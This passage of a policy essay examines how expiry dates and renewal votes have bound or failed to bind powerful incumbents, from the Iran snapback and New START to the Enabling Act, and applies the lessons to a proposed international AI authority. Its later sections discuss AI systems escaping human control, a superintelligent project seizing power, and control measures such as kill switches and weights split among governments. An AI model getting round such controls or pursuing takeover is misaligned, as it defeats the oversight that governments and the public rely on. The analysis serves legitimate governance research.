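Galbraith argues that trigger terminations make wary governments more willing to adopt a measure, and make those who carry it out listen to anyone who can trigger its end. But she thinks the threshold for Iran was so low that it barely protected against arbitrary use. For most resolutions she would prefer a higher threshold, such as requiring two permanent members or a majority of the Council to act together.

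The first attempt to use snapback failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to use it. President Trump had taken the United States out of the deal in 2018, but his administration notified the Council in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the country as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected or refused to support the claim, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

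By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. With the October expiry approaching, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors return and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran agreed with the IAEA on a framework for inspections, but the three governments thought this was not enough. On 19 September only four members voted to continue the relief. A week later a Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

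Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. In their view, Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on 18 October. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were obvious. Iran also abandoned its new framework with the IAEA.

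Snapback worked as designed inside the Security Council, where Russia could not veto the return of sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them. An AI authority could adopt a similar rule that automatically restores limits on training if a member breaks an agreement to relax them. The rule would be most effective where a few cooperative countries could enforce the limits, for instance by withholding chips, and least effective where every major power had to comply.

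### The end of New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, no higher authority could impose limits on Russia and the United States. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two governments had already used the extension it allowed, so to keep limits they needed either an informal promise or a new treaty, which in the United States requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

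Monitoring had broken down well before the limits ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would still observe the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump first called this a good idea, but the two sides had no formal agreement when the treaty expired. He then called for a new and better treaty, and his administration wanted future limits to include China.

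An earlier lapse had done much less harm. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and New START entered into force only in February 2011. Inspections stopped during those 14 months, but the two governments promised to act in the spirit of the old treaty and were close to finishing its replacement. Another treaty, with looser limits on warheads, was still in force. The approaching expiry had helped to prompt negotiations in 2009. The 2026 expiry had no such effect, when the two governments were at odds over Ukraine and the American government did not want to be tied to limits that left out China. An expiry date can make governments decide whether to renew limits, but some may prefer to have none.

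### Europe's way around its own renewals

The economic sanctions that the European Union first imposed on Russia in 2014 have needed far more renewal votes. They normally last six months, and all 27 governments must agree to renew them. The EU has never let them lapse, but Hungary, whose government under Viktor Orbán opposed much of the policy, repeatedly used the renewal dates as leverage. In January 2025 it dropped its objections after receiving assurances about energy supplies. In March it helped get several people removed from a related list of sanctioned individuals, which also needs renewal twice a year.

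The short renewal cycle caused particular difficulty with the Russian central bank's assets. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the G7 countries planned a loan to Ukraine, to be repaid from the income on these assets. American officials worried that one EU government could release the assets at any renewal and leave the lenders without security. They asked for a 36-month cycle, but Hungary blocked the change.

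On 12 December 2025 the EU used another legal basis, an emergency power in its treaties that requires only a qualified majority, normally 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. The new regulation keeps the assets frozen until Russia has ended the war, paid compensation and met other conditions. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, and Orbán called the method unlawful. Critics had a fair point, because governments had agreed to unanimity for foreign policy and the emergency power was meant for economic difficulties.

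Supporters wanted the assets to be available for a large new loan to Ukraine. A week later EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit instead, largely because Belgium, where most of the assets were, feared legal claims. The freeze stayed in place but no longer needed a vote every six months to continue.

The result partly resembles Caron's proposal. A single government can no longer release the money, nor can it keep the money frozen if a qualified majority wants to release it. Members of an AI authority who need to rely on a limit for years, as Ukraine's lenders needed to rely on the freeze, might accept the same compromise. They would have to write the voting rule into the charter at the start, because changing it just before a difficult renewal looks like cheating to the side that loses its veto.

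### The forum that became permanent

Governments have also dropped expiry dates from bodies they trust. In 2005 a UN summit in Tunis asked the Secretary-General to set up the Internet Governance Forum, where officials, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. The forum cannot make binding decisions. It was a compromise between governments that wanted more international control of the internet and others, led by the United States, that did not.

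The Internet Governance Forum first met in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The UN General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made it permanent in December 2025. The first renewal led to some reform. Critics complained that the annual meetings produced too little, and in 2012 a UN working group recommended that the forum publish more tangible results and find steadier funding. Progress was slow, partly because the forum relied on donations. Supporters of permanence argued that it could not plan ahead while its future was in doubt.

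This history fits Koremenos's model of a trial period followed by permanence fairly well. Governments also risked little, because members don't have to follow the forum's recommendations. An AI authority with power to stop training runs would be much harder to make permanent on the same terms, even if it had performed well for twenty years, because its members would be giving up their best chance to change it.

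## Expiry dates imposed on rulers and central banks

A president who commands the army and has appointed the judges has power over the people who are supposed to make him leave. An authority that controlled the most capable AI systems might have similar power over its members. The Internet Governance Forum had no such power over the governments that renewed its mandate, and UN peacekeepers and inspectors had very little, so rulers and central banks with fixed terms are probably the closest historical test of whether an expiry date could bind such an authority. Some left or closed on time, and in most of those cases somebody they did not control was able and willing to act when the date came.

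### How presidents get past their term limits

A term limit is like a sunset clause on one person's time in office. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers nearly every country whose constitution has limited presidential terms at any point since 2000. It identifies 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out by August 2018. It counts serious attempts to stay in office, such as a proposed amendment or a court case, but not jokes or passing remarks.

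The study counted 60 attempts to stay in office, of which 40 succeeded. By that count, about 26% of expiring terms led to an attempt, although the study's summary gives the share as a third. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the leaders tried. None simply ignored the constitution, and 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in elections.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
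|---|---|---|
| **Amend the constitution** | 40 | 25 |
| **Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms** | 5 | 5 |
| **Have the courts reinterpret the limit** | 6 | 5 |
| **Install a successor whom the old president expects to control** | 6 | 2 |
| **Delay the election** | 3 | 3 |

The success rates reflect differences between the presidents more than differences between the methods. All 16 amendments to abolish term limits passed, while 11 of the 15 to allow one extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the most powerful presidents tried to abolish the limit outright and weaker ones sought only an extra term.

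An expiry date can lose its force after the people who negotiated it have given up their other means of pressure, as happened in Tajikistan. The deal that ended its civil war in 1997 led to a limit of one seven-year presidential term, partly to give the Islamist opposition a chance at the presidency, so President Emomali Rahmon was due to leave in 2006. By 2003 many opposition fighters had disarmed or joined the state's forces, and he held a referendum that let him run again. Another referendum in 2016 removed the limit for him.

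When presidents failed to stay past their term limits, the usual reason was widespread popular resistance, Versteeg and colleagues report. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped an amendment the day before it was due to reach parliament because he realised it might lose. The only court to stop a president was Colombia's constitutional court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried, and the president dissolved it. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

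The paper concludes that opponents should put their effort into broad protest movements and not rely on judges. That advice is reasonable, though the comparison may overstate the effect of protest a little, since people are more likely to protest against a president who already looks likely to lose. Term limits help protesters because a two-term limit is easy to check, so a president's opponents can all see when he is breaking it, even if they agree on nothing else. A charter that let an AI authority continue "while the risk remains serious" would give its opponents no equally clear sign that the authority had outlasted its mandate.

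Most presidents whose terms ran out made no attempt to stay, though some must have wanted to. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not pursued it because he knew it would fail. A limit can therefore work without anyone enforcing it, provided the incumbent expects that someone would. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a term out of office, and that their rivals can gain strength in the meantime.

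A president who leaves office may also lose more power than he expects. Vladimir Putin kept control while Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia, but four of the six attempts to rule through a successor failed. Rafael Correa of Ecuador handed over to his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, in 2017. Within a year Moreno had held a referendum that barred Correa from running again.

### Augustus's ten-year command

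In 27 BC Augustus, who had won Rome's civil wars, announced that he would give up his powers. The Senate responded by putting him in charge of a large group of provinces. Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*, says that Augustus returned the weaker provinces to the Senate and kept the stronger ones, on the grounds that they were insecure. Most of the legions were in the provinces he kept, which gave him what *The Augustan Empire* calls "command of almost the whole of the Roman army".

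The command was for only ten years. Dio adds that Augustus promised to restore order within that time and to hand the provinces back sooner if he finished early. He did return Cyprus and southern Gaul in 22 BC, but neither needed an army. He also judged for himself whether a province was peaceful.

In 18 BC Augustus extended his term by five years, which he said would be enough, but Dio records that he obtained five more not long afterwards. Three ten-year renewals followed, the last in AD 13, a year before he died. Dio says in one passage that Augustus added the first extension himself and in another that it was voted, though by then there was probably little difference between the two.

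Dio attributes the renewals to Augustus's control of both the money and the soldiers. He was writing more than two centuries later and may have made the outcome look more inevitable than it was, but it is hard to see how the Senate could have enforced a refusal. Later emperors took power for life but still celebrated every ten years as if renewing it.

The renewals helped Augustus look like a magistrate with a job to do rather than a king. He used the first one to give his general Agrippa nearly equal powers for the same five years, which gave Rome a second ruler if Augustus was assassinated. The expiry date did lead to a change in the regime, but it was a change Augustus had chosen.

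### How Hitler's government renewed its own powers

The German Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Article 5 set the act to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the existing one, according to the translation from German History in Documents and Images.

The act needed a two-thirds majority. The government had already excluded all 81 Communist deputies, according to Morsey (2010), *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the act. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were under arrest or had fled, and the other 94 voted against. Hitler told the deputies that he expected to use the powers only in emergencies. Reinhold Maier, a liberal who voted in favour, told an inquiry in 1947 that he had not believed Hitler's promises. He had hoped that if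 parliament survived, even without power, it might one day recover some.

By the end of 1933 the Nazi party was the only one left. The act had expressly protected both chambers of the legislature, yet the government abolished the upper one in February 1934. The clause about a new cabinet became useless that August, when President Hindenburg, the only person who could have dismissed Hitler, died and Hitler took over his powers. Nobody was then left who could enforce either part of Article 5, nearly three years before the expiry date.

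Morsey's documents show how the government then extended the act. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, drafted a permanent law to replace it. At a cabinet meeting on 26 January 1937 Hitler said he would rather extend the existing act for now, partly because of how a change would look abroad. Four days later parliament unanimously extended it to 1941. On 30 January 1939 an official gave Hitler a note of the new expiry date. Hitler asked for an extension to 10 May 1943, and parliament passed it the same day.

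Parliament did not meet in time for the next renewal. In March 1943 an official listed the options, one of which was to let the act lapse. He thought hardly anyone would notice, because only a few lawyers still remembered that the cabinet's power to make laws depended on it. Hitler instead ordered the cabinet by decree to carry on. He reserved the right to have parliament confirm the decree, but parliament never did. The jurist Gerhard Wacke wrote in 1944 that the expiry had been a mere formality.

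The cabinet made 986 laws in this way between 1933 and 1945, according to figures that Morsey reprints. Parliament passed seven in the same period, two of which were the extensions.

A shorter term for Germany's 1933 Enabling Act would hardly have helped, since Hitler had banned or broken up the other parties within four months. The act's main defect as a temporary measure was that it gave the cabinet enough power to remake the body that would vote on renewal. An AI authority could do something similar without arresting anyone. If it could decide which governments counted as members in good standing, for example, it could suspend the ones most likely to vote against it.

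### How the Second Bank lost its charter

The Second Bank of the United States was also a powerful incumbent. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, then chartered the Second Bank in 1816 for 20 years. It was a mostly private company that held the federal government's deposits and issued a large part of the country's paper money. It lent to members of Congress and newspaper editors, and Senator Daniel Webster was one of its lawyers.

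President Andrew Jackson disliked the Bank. *National bank veto* notes that its supporters applied to renew the charter in January 1832, four years before it ran out. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, and Senator Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson that year, hoped to force him to take a position before the election. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. The Senate then voted 22 to 19 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed.

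Several arguments in Jackson's *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States* apply to renewal in general. The 1816 charter had promised that Congress would create no rival bank for 20 years, and the new bill extended the promise by 15. Jackson replied that members of Congress "may not limit the discretion of their successors". Jefferson had objected to permanent laws for much the same reason. The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank in 1819, but Jackson argued that a president deciding whether to sign a bill must judge its constitutionality for himself. He also expected the coming election to show what the public thought.

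Jackson also objected to the price. He estimated that the monopoly was worth $17 million, and the bill sold it for $3 million in yearly instalments. Other citizens had offered better terms, but the bill did not let them compete. He wrote that it was based on the idea that the present stockholders had a right to the government's favour because they already enjoyed it. Existing members of an AI authority could easily come to see their seats and voting shares the same way.

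The sunset clause decided this dispute. Both houses had just voted to keep the Bank, so they would hardly have repealed a permanent charter. Because the charter was due to expire, Jackson needed only to veto its renewal and have the support of just over a third of one house.

The government also had powers that the Bank could not take away. Voters re-elected Jackson in November 1832. The next year he dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to stop depositing federal money in the Bank, and the replacement sent the money to state banks. Biddle cut lending, partly hoping that a shortage of credit would make Congress give in, but the cuts persuaded many people that the Bank did have too much power. The federal charter expired in 1836, and the Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841.

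Biddle could hurt the economy, but he had no soldiers and no veto, and he could not choose the president. The state banks mattered too, because they gave the government somewhere else to keep its money.

The Bank's end did little for reform. Jackson wrote that a bank without its faults was quite possible, and that he would have cheerfully drafted a plan if Congress had asked. But the United States then had no central bank for 77 years. State banks lent heavily, and a financial crisis began in 1837, though historians disagree about how much the loss of the Bank contributed to it.

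### How the Federal Reserve lost its end date

Congress was still wary of concentrated power when it created another central bank in 1913. It set up 12 regional banks instead of one, as the Kansas City Fed's *The Political History of Central Banking in the United States* explains, and gave them 20-year charters like those of the two earlier banks. The charters were due to expire in 1934, but the McFadden Act made them permanent in February 1927.

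In *McFadden Act of 1927*, Richardson, Park and colleagues give two main reasons why Congress removed the expiry date from the Federal Reserve Banks' charters. First, bankers, businessmen and politicians agreed that the Federal Reserve had done what its founders wanted. Since it opened, growth had been fast, recessions short and interest rates stable, and the dollar had become one of the world's leading currencies. Second, everyone knew that Congress had refused to recharter either of the two earlier central banks. That history made people doubt whether the Federal Reserve would last, and Congress wanted to reassure them.

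Congress was moving away from fixed terms for banks in general. Ordinary national banks also had 20-year charters, which Congress had extended in 1882 and 1902. When the oldest of these banks neared the end of another term, the official who supervised them drafted one bill to extend their charters by 20 years and another to remove the time limit, and the House passed the second (*National banking under the Federal Reserve System*). By 1927, making charters permanent may have seemed routine. Most of the controversy over the McFadden Act was about a separate provision on whether national banks could open branches.

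The timing was lucky for the Federal Reserve. Richardson and colleagues point out that if Congress had waited, it would have debated renewal during the Great Depression and might have decided differently. Thousands of banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many economists now think the Federal Reserve's mistakes made the Depression much worse. Congress had judged it on about twelve years of mostly good times. The members of an AI authority might be tempted to judge the authority the same way after a quiet first decade.

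It is less clear that keeping the date would have been better. A vote in 1934 might have abolished the central bank in the middle of a banking crisis. Congress also managed to reform the bank without an expiry date. The Banking Act of 1935 moved power from the regional banks to a board in Washington and removed the Treasury secretary from that board. Congress could do this because it could still amend the law by ordinary majorities, subject to the president's veto. Permanence is far less risky when an outside body can change the rules at any time, but the members of an AI authority would usually need near-unanimity to change its rules.

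### Who can enforce a date

These cases suggest that an expiry date binds a powerful incumbent only if someone outside the incumbent's control can enforce it. Jackson and the crowds in Burkina Faso could do so, but the Roman Senate and the German parliament could not. Some other cases fit this condition less well.

Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, held power for more than 70 years and controlled most of what might have checked it. Even so, each of its presidents left after a single six-year term, because the party's other politicians enforced the limit. Versteeg and colleagues, drawing on research into dictatorships, explain that a term limit assures ambitious members of a regime that their turn may come, so they have less reason to plot a coup. The enforcers therefore need to be independent of the person in office, but they can belong to the same organisation. This kind of enforcement did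 not limit the PRI's own time in power, which its politicians had every reason to prolong.

Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost power through a vote that his own constitution scheduled for 1988, in which 56% of voters refused him another eight years. Pinochet, who ran the army but did not fully control the military junta, wanted emergency powers. The junta's other commanders refused, and the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won. Pinochet had presumably expected to win, which may be why he let the vote go ahead.

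Mauritania is harder to explain. President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz had come to power in a coup, and members of his party petitioned to abolish his term limit, yet he stepped down in 2019 in favour of an old ally. Perhaps he expected resistance, or thought that the ally would protect him. A court later sent him to prison for corruption, and some other rulers may hold on to office because of it. Founders who want an authority's leaders to leave on time would do well to decide in advance how those leaders will be treated after they leave.

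The Federal Reserve is a different kind of exception, because Congress could have enforced its charter's expiry date but chose to abolish it while things were going well. Even with an independent enforcer, an expiry date works only if the enforcer still wants it when it arrives. A charter could guard against a hasty decision by forbidding any vote on permanence until the final year of a term. This would also stop an incumbent from choosing when to hold the vote, as Biddle tried to do.

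For an AI authority, the condition has to hold on the last day of the term as well as the first. In the Reichstag, 94 members voted against the Enabling Act in March 1933, but none voted against its renewal in 1937. The AI authority's members would need to keep something it could not absorb during the term, such as its funding, the court that interpreted its charter or a share of control over its AI hardware.

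## Expiry and review in proposals for governing advanced AI

Some plans for governing AI include shared control of hardware. Forethought would give every founding government of its joint AGI project access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Scher and colleagues describe similar switches as an option for their treaty but leave them out of the draft. Finke assumes none exist and that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The three plans differ just as much over when the arrangement should end.

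The table compares their clauses with the rules for two bodies that the UN created in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

| | Term | Default if nobody agrees | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty by Scher and colleagues** | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | The treaty continues unchanged | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus | Member states, through sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |
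| **Agreement by Finke** | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | The limits end | All parties, or a subset named in advance | The parties, mainly through the damage to a violator's reputation |
| **AGI project by Forethought** | Until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first | Not stated | Governments with two-thirds of the votes | Founding governments, through shared switches and divided control of the AI model |
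| **UN panel and Dialogue** | No end date, but a possible decision on their future in 2027 | Not stated | The UN General Assembly | Nobody, since neither body can bind governments |

### A permanent treaty with regular reviews

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would call a conference of all members every three years to examine how the treaty was working. Members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations. It could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so most governments would have no vote on changes.

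*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar wording but goes to the other extreme on amendments. Any member could propose one, but a single member's objection would defeat it. If the treaty's council recommended the change, a member's silence for 90 days would count as consent, much as Madison suggested for old laws. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

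The annotated draft contains one small sunset clause. In an emergency, the head of the agency could change the limit on computing power immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. The founders of a global AI authority could easily copy this rule, which puts an end date on hasty decisions without putting the whole treaty at risk.

Both drafts make it very hard to leave. A government could withdraw on 12 months' notice under the usual clause about extraordinary events, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. These rules are reasonable, because a country that left with its chips could start racing to build superintelligence the next day. But they also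 deprive members of a means of demanding reform. European governments won better terms at Intelsat partly because they could threaten to take some of their business elsewhere, and a government that must surrender its chips to leave cannot make a similar threat.

The two leading members, the United States and China, would also be hard to inspect against their will. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, and the two would rely on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other. The annotated draft requires only a majority of its 15-member council for such an inspection.

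### Five years to decide when limits may relax

Governments do not yet know how they would tell that larger training runs had become safe, and Finke would use a five-year term to settle this. During the term, a new organisation would draft relaxation conditions, which are tests that would raise the limit on computing power once met. The tests would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties accepted the tests, the limit would rise in steps. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

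The idea comes partly from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on any emissions cuts. AI is changing much faster than the ozone layer was, so Finke would start the limits immediately and postpone only the tests for relaxing them.

Finke grades several possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify but does badly on accuracy, because the danger may not have passed when the date arrives. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide but harder to judge. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. An organisation that relied on the first result would have certified the system too early.

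Companies that wanted to expand would try to meet the conditions for lifting the limits whether or not the danger had passed. If a condition required a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require twelve. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so parties could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

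### Temporary rules for an AGI project

The draft treaty for Forethought's project is an interim arrangement, like the Intelsat agreement on which it is modelled. Lasting arrangements would be due by 2035 if the project reached AGI in 2030, and by 2045 if it reached AGI in 2043. An expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived. Members who wanted to delay the talks could argue that AGI had not arrived because people still did some jobs more cheaply than AI, but only until 2045.

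The draft has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. At Intelsat, the temporary rules stayed in force until members replaced them. If the same happened here, the United States would keep most of the votes for as long as it could prolong the negotiations.

The United States could also hold a larger share of the votes than its planned 52% of shares. The other eight founders would receive 15%, and 10% would be reserved for countries that follow the project's rules. The remaining 23% would go on sale to other governments and to companies, but companies would have no votes. Until other governments bought some of those shares, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, including amending the treaty.

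The draft treaty also leaves out the requirement in Forethought's outline that six of the nine founders agree. This may be an oversight, since Forethought warns that many of its details are probably wrong. But without that requirement, the United States could begin by writing the lasting arrangements alone.

### The UN bodies due for review in 2027

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which passed without a vote, created the UN's scientific panel and the Dialogue. The panel has 40 members and writes a yearly report that is not allowed to prescribe policy. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. Neither body deals with military AI.

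The resolution's last paragraph provides that their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" at a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 set of UN commitments on digital technology. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027. The UN General Assembly did not specify what would happen if it made no decision, but both bodies would presumably continue, since nothing in the resolution ends them.

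The panel's members also serve fixed terms, which run from February 2026 to February 2029 according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. If the Assembly then appointed no replacements, the panel would still formally exist but would have no members.

The United States objects to the panel. The Inquirer quotes an American official as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it cannot close this panel by itself the way Russia closed the panel on North Korea.

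The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to look for common ground on priorities for governing AI before the review that September. The review should therefore have some preparatory work to build on, as the Intelsat conference did. But the first Dialogue ended with governments still disagreeing about which institutions they wanted. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The two bodies may well survive the review because, as with the Internet Governance Forum, governments risk little by keeping them.

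### What governments might learn by waiting

Forethought expects the designers of the lasting rules to know more than the founders, because they will have seen how AGI changes the world and can ask AI systems for help. Some of the first rules would also go out of date. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, because AI might allow extremely fast population growth, for instance through digital citizens. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control. Forethought concedes that fixed shares might eventually become very unfair, which is a good reason to set a date for revising them.

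Finke adds that a few years under the limits would produce evidence about how they affected safety research. Founders could hardly get that evidence in advance.

Waiting is useful only if there is still time to act on what people learn. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN scientific panel warned in July that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". This is a reason to begin with strict limits on AI, but it does not settle how long the body that enforces them should last.

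Nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Because of this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues would begin with an indefinite halt and end it early if the work went well, whereas Finke would begin with five years and add more if necessary.

The choice depends on which mistake is easier to correct. If a halt lasts too long, people lose benefits, but governments can still end it. If a halt ends too early and somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the mistake may be impossible to correct. That favours Scher and colleagues' position on the limits themselves. But an authority that lasts too long may become strong enough to refuse to close, which favours a fixed term for its powers.

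### When the project is stronger than its members

A promise to renegotiate is worth little if one side can safely break it. Forethought thinks that a project with superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. If it did so in the first year after AGI, the other members would have little to bargain with by the fifth year. They would have much more bargaining power before AGI, when the project still needed their chips, equipment and engineers. Founders could start the talks at an earlier milestone, such as when AI does most of the project's own research, but they would then know less about the world they were writing rules for.

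Forethought proposes several safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the nine countries. Decrypting them would require the agreement of six countries, so any four could block it. The rules for the AI's behaviour should also prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person.

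These safeguards would probably work better against a sudden seizure than against a gradual one. Somebody has to unlock the weights before the model can do useful work, and a government that controls the building might find a way to copy them. The United States could also try to disconnect the switches in the half of the data centres on its territory. The other founders might hesitate to use a switch until it was too late, because they would be shutting down systems that their own economies relied on and might face retaliation.

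Scher and colleagues mention three further methods. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if an owner left the treaty.

A licence that needs regular approval fits an expiry date better than a switch does, because the project has to persuade members to let it continue, whereas a switch stops the project only if a member acts against it. Scher and colleagues think these methods already exist or would need only a little investment. That may be optimistic, because the locks would have to withstand years of attack by governments that physically held the chips.

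Finke deliberately assumes that governments have no such controls. A government's reputation would still matter if it wanted to keep trading with the others, but Finke is unsure how much a country with advanced AI would gain from that trade. Finke's agreement therefore has no good way to deal with a party that has a decisive lead.

### The race when limits end

Finke acknowledges that the agreement might need extra rules to stop developers from preparing for its end. Such rules would make the agreement harder to enforce.

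Raising the limit in steps would make developers' preparations less useful. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. If it ended overnight, a well-prepared developer might go straight to a thousand times more, 10^27, where Forethought's project would start to require approval. If the limit tripled every year instead, the developer would have to wait more than six years to train a model on that scale. Under Finke's plan, though, the limit rises gradually only if the parties agree on the conditions, and otherwise it ends at once.

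In Finke's main version every party has to agree, so a single government that wanted to race could make the limits lapse by rejecting both the conditions and an extension. Finke suggests that the parties could let a smaller group decide if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would prevent a government outside the group from ending the limits, but not a powerful state inside it. The snapback procedure for Iran had a safer default, because the old restrictions returned if the Security Council could not agree to keep them lifted.

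### Whether three years is too long

Scher and colleagues say that their three-year interval between reviews may need to be shorter. They cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. Over three years that is a factor of 27, so a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. Finke uses a more recent measure of pace, the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The Chinese models are about seven months behind, which is about a fifth of the three-year interval.

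The factor of 27 assumes that the treaty's ban on research into better algorithms fails completely. Scher and colleagues would also let a technical body update the limits at any time, without waiting for a conference, unless the Council objected. A government accused of a violation would have to explain itself within five days.

The limits could therefore probably keep up with moderate progress. The slower cycle would mainly affect political complaints, such as a demand by India or Brazil for a seat on the Council. An annual conference would give such countries more chances to complain, but the United States and China would still decide.

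### AI advice for the incumbent

None of these proposals deals directly with the risk that an authority would use AI to win its own renewal. In the bargaining model described earlier, an incumbent that drafts the renewal asks for the most that members will accept. In practice it has to guess, and caution may lead it to ask for less. For example, members might accept powers of 80 on a scale of 100 when the authority asks for only 65. By using AI to predict their response more accurately, the authority could gain another 15 points without deceiving anyone. It could also use AI to work out which small concessions would win the last few votes.

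Forethought hopes that AI will help people design the lasting arrangements, but the best advice might come from systems that belong to the incumbent project. Forethought's rule against loyalty to one country or person would not prohibit a system that favoured the project as a whole. Members could buy access only to the models that the project chose to release.

AI advisers from outside the project would probably be weaker than the project's own, because members would have promised to stop frontier training elsewhere. A better solution would be an independent reviewer with full access to the project's best models, provided it could check whether those models were giving honest advice.

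### Limits that never relax

Some people think certain limits should have no end date. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. A permanent ban would give developers no date to prepare for, and nobody would have to certify that the danger had passed.

International law makes such a ban hard to leave, though not impossible. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot withdraw on its own from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, but a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can be an exception. Finke thinks a government might use this exception if a country outside the treaty came close to building more advanced AI than the treaty's members had. Finke also warns that governments with no acceptable way out are more likely to cheat.

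A permanent limit on computing power could also become too loose, if better algorithms made small training runs dangerous, or too strict, if researchers learned to make large ones safe. Finke suggests that governments might instead ban dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help. A ban that covered only dangerous systems would never need relaxing, but nobody yet has a test for such abilities that developers could not cheat.

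### Preparing for a crisis instead

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will make rapid progress towards global rules until something goes badly wrong. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own companies by treaty, and China will not give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. A serious crisis could weaken such objections and force governments to decide quickly. The paper cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board.

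They recommend that governments prepare treaty texts in advance and agree on which risks are unacceptable. They also recommend that national AI safety institutes have formal emergency powers and that companies have procedures for shutting down a model quickly. In the cases they studied, the response worked best when it could build on existing institutions and experts.

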